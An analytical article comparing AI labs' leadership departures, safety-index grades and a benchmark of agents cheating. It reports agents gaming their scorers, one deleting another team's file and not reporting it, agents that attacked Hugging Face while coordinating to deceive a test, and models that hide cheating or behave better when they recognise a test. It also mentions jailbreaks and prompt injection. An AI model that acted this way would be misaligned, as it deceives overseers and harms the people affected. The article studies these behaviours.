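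The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were more worried about Google DeepMind's structure. They couldn't tell which internal body, if any, could stop a launch independently of senior executives. They also credited the lab with extending its Frontier Safety Framework to manipulation, misalignment and models that only its own staff use. Google launched several Gemini 4 models in November, five months after Shazeer and Jumper left.

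### New leaders at Meta and Alibaba

Yann LeCun, the famous scientist who founded Meta's AI research lab in 2013, announced in November 2025 that he was leaving. He had argued for years that language models alone would not reach human-level intelligence, and he wanted to build systems that learn how the physical world works. He had also long thought that fears of an AI catastrophe were overblown, so Meta did not lose someone who had been urging it to delay launches over catastrophic risk.

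Meta had already moved money and authority elsewhere. In mid-2025 it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, and hired Shengjia Zhao from OpenAI as the lab's chief scientist. That October it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, and Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. This may be good management, but it also shows a preference for speed. Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team two years earlier, when LeCun was still chief AI scientist.

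Meta's grade in the AI Safety Index nonetheless rose from D to D+ between the winter and summer editions, around the time LeCun left. The reviewers credited Meta with a more detailed safety framework and with rewards for outsiders who report flaws relevant to catastrophic risk, but criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. LeCun's exit probably had nothing to do with the higher grade, since American and European legal deadlines were approaching and several companies published fuller frameworks at about the same time. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, but xAI's fall from fourth to seventh accounts for part of that rise.

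Alibaba lost Lin Junyang, the technical lead of its Qwen models, in March 2026. Lin announced the resignation in a brief post without giving a reason, and press reports connected it with a reorganisation of the team. Alibaba's chief executive accepted the resignation and told staff that the company would keep investing in its models. Alibaba's index grade stayed at D- that July. The company had no published safety framework for the departure to weaken, and a security team outside Qwen also handled part of its safety work. The reviewers found Alibaba more open than other Chinese developers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

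### Thinking Machines and richer rivals

Thinking Machines, Mira Murati's start-up, lost three of its six co-founders for reasons that had little to do with safety. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in October 2025, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026, along with Sam Schoenholz, an early researcher. At least two more researchers left within days.

The companies disagree about how Zoph left. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites a report that Murati told staff she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". Fidji Simo of OpenAI told her staff that Zoph had informed Murati on a Monday that he was considering leaving, that Murati fired him two days later, and that OpenAI did not share the concerns about his conduct. Simo also said OpenAI had been working on the hires for several weeks. If so, Zoph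 was probably preparing to leave before any dismissal, but the accusation could still be true.

Money seems to have been the main attraction. A former OpenAI researcher in touch with the start-up's staff told Kahn and Goldman that people were getting "insane packages" to return. Thinking Machines had raised about $2 billion, but a young company can't match the cash Meta or OpenAI can offer, and its shares are a riskier reward. It may also have had trouble getting enough chips. The researcher described frustration about which products it would build, but thought the company had since dealt with this. He also suggested that OpenAI had wanted to damage the start-up's fundraising, because investors dislike seeing founders leave.

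The effect on safety is almost impossible to observe. By January 2026 the company had released one product, a tool for adapting other developers' open models. Three founders remained that month, including Lilian Weng, who used to run safety systems at OpenAI. The case is more useful for showing how to count departures. Safe Superintelligence lost its co-founder Daniel Gross to Meta, and OpenAI got back three people it had lost. A tally of departures from OpenAI leaves out those returns, so it overstates how much experience OpenAI has lost.

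### Anthropic keeps its founders

Anthropic has the steadiest leadership of the American start-ups. SignalFire, an investment firm that tracks careers, estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there two years after joining, against 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. The figures are more than a year old and count all staff equally, whatever their role, but they fit the impression that people left OpenAI more readily.

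Even so, some of Anthropic's safety staff have left. Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter describing a world in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, at Anthropic and elsewhere. Anthropic thanked him and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of all its safeguards. Joe Benton left for METR in August, and Jacob Coxon resigned in September.

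Memorandum's *AI's Safety Brain Drain* treats Sharma's resignation as a sign that even a company founded on safety can't resist commercial pressure, but his letter is too general to support that. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training 15 days after his resignation. His departure can hardly have caused the change, since rewriting such a policy and getting board approval would take longer than that. He may have known the change was coming, but he didn't say so.

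That policy change suggests that keeping the founders is not enough to preserve a lab's safety commitments. Anthropic still had the people who made the original promise, and they decided to withdraw it. The AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped commitments to pause, and that some of the companies had made these commitments depend on what competitors do. Labs with high and low retention retreated from the same kind of promise in the same period, as one would expect if competition were the cause.

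### Comparing the labs

The AI Safety Index is the most recent broad rating of these companies. Seven outside experts graded each company in six areas, using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their scores on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The founder counts below include the founder who runs the company. Meta's and Alibaba's AI teams belong to much older businesses, so the table lists the departure of a research leader instead of a founder count.

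| Lab | Founders who remain | Safety leaders who left | Safety framework | Index grade, July 2026 | Winter grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Apparently all 7 | Head of safeguards research | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 | C+ (2.66) | C+ |
| OpenAI | 3 of 11 in late 2024 | Heads of Superalignment, AGI Readiness and safety systems | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | C (2.28) | C+ |
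| Google DeepMind | 2 of 3 | Google's two Ethical AI leaders, 2020–21 | Frontier Safety Framework | C (2.01) | C |
| Meta | Research lab's founder left | No recent case is well known | Public, with more detail than before | D+ (1.32) | D |
| Alibaba | Qwen's technical lead left | No case is well known | None public by June 2026 | D- (0.87) | D- |
| xAI | 1 of 12 | Three senior leaders, Dec 2025 | Public, but with no link to release decisions | F (0.65) | D |
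| Thinking Machines | 3 of 6 in Jan 2026 | No case is well known | Not in the index | None | None |

The four labs with comparable figures provide only weak evidence that retention is important. Ranked by the share of founders who remain, they are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Their order in the index is the same except that OpenAI is ahead of Google DeepMind. But four of the 24 possible orders match the founder ranking at least this closely, so a match this good would occur one time in six even if the two rankings were unrelated.

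Mistral, the French developer, is a counterexample. Its three founders still appear to be in charge, yet it scored 0.33, the lowest of the nine companies. The reviewers complained that its leaders consistently play down the dangers of frontier AI. Keeping all of its founders won't necessarily make a lab more careful if they hold that view.

The index is an imperfect measure of safety practice. It relies heavily on what companies publish, so a lab that writes good documents can outscore one that does more testing but publishes less about it. Two of its indicators are whether a company answered the institute's survey, which xAI and Alibaba did not, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 public statement on superintelligence. OpenAI's grade is also based on evidence from before the Hugging Face attack and the summer's reorganisation of its safety teams.

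### How often the models cheat

Testing the models directly avoids the problem of well-written documents. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* at the start of December 2026. It includes a benchmark for reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by cheating. An agent may tamper with the program that scores it, reach a goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or cross a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report this. Gray Swan uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

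| Model | Lab | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

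OpenAI ranked first for how well its models behave, although founder retention would predict Anthropic first, Google DeepMind second and OpenAI third. Using each lab's best result, four of the six possible pairs of labs are in the order that founder retention predicts, and a random ranking would match at least that many 38% of the time. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as Google's entry, only three of the six pairs match, which is the number expected by chance.

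The estimates are rough, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic may be small. But sampling error can't explain the gap between those two labs and xAI.

The two Google models are even harder to explain by retention, because they come from the same company. Their cheating rates differ by 55 percentage points, more than the 50 points between OpenAI's best model and Grok 4.7. Size might be part of the reason, since Google uses the name Flash for its faster, cheaper models, but OpenAI's Sol is also cheaper than Astra and cheated in only 1.1% of runs. How a lab trained a particular model probably matters more than who had recently left. Anthropic's Opus line also improved from 14.1% to 4.1% in one step.

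OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to work on cheating. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were trying to cheat on a test. According to Faisal, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages, partly about how to deceive the program that scored them. Four months later, OpenAI released the model with the lowest cheating rate in the tracker, even though it had lost its head of safety systems and reorganised the people who worked on the problem. Embarrassment and commercial need may have mattered more than continuity of staff, since an agent that fakes its results is hard to sell.

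For the same reason, a low cheating rate is weak evidence of how a lab handles dangers that don't annoy customers. Gray Swan tests misuse separately. Single attempts to bypass the safeguards and get help with biological weapons succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. The ranking changes for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Google's newest models were among the most resistant to it. The tracker also doesn't cover the areas in which departures should do the most harm, which are unreleased models, the time that testers had before launch, and whether anyone inside could have stopped the release.

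The figures could also be too low. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a separate study of cheating in which another AI model read each agent's reasoning and actions. The institute warns that this monitor can miss cases, so its results are minimum estimates. Any benchmark can similarly underestimate cheating if an agent hides it well or behaves better because it recognises a test.

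Gray Swan isn't entirely independent of the labs it ranks. It pays for the public tests itself, under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to developers and names Anthropic and OpenAI among its platform's users. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, and OpenAI ranked first. There is no evidence that these ties affected the scores, and the company publishes its results for every model and environment. But it keeps the test questions private so that labs can't train on them, which also prevents outsiders from repeating the tests.

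### Other differences between the labs

The attitude of a lab's leaders could explain both poor safety work and departures. A chief executive who sees safeguards as an obstacle will hire few people to build them, and cautious employees will be more inclined to leave. xAI fits this description, if its former staff are right about Musk. In that case, a board that persuaded the founders to stay, perhaps with more shares, would not have changed the attitude that caused both problems. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, started the company because of their views on safety, so their long tenure and the company's higher rating may both come from those views.

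Age is another possible explanation for the failing grades. All three companies that failed the index (xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) were founded in 2023. A young lab has had less time to hire testers and write policies, and because it starts behind its rivals, it has a strong incentive to catch up before doing that work. But a young lab can still do it. Anthropic published its first safety framework in 2023, when it was between two and three years old, and xAI had reached that age when it received its F.

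Money explains who moves between labs better than it explains how careful the labs are. It accounts for much of what happened at Thinking Machines, and perhaps for Shazeer's and Jumper's decisions. But Meta and Alibaba do far worse on safety than their wealth would suggest. A rich company can afford a large safety team and still decide to spend the money on chips or on hiring a rival's founders.

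These explanations overlap too much to separate with so few labs. xAI is young, had catching up to do, has a leader who prizes speed, and lost nearly all its founders, so its failing grade fits every explanation equally well. Labs where these factors point in different directions are more useful. Mistral kept its founders and scored worst. OpenAI lost most of its founders and several heads of safety, but its index score was second only to Anthropic's and its newest model cheated least. Both cases count against founder retention as the main cause. But losing the few people who run the tests or can stop a launch may still do harm that neither rating would detect.
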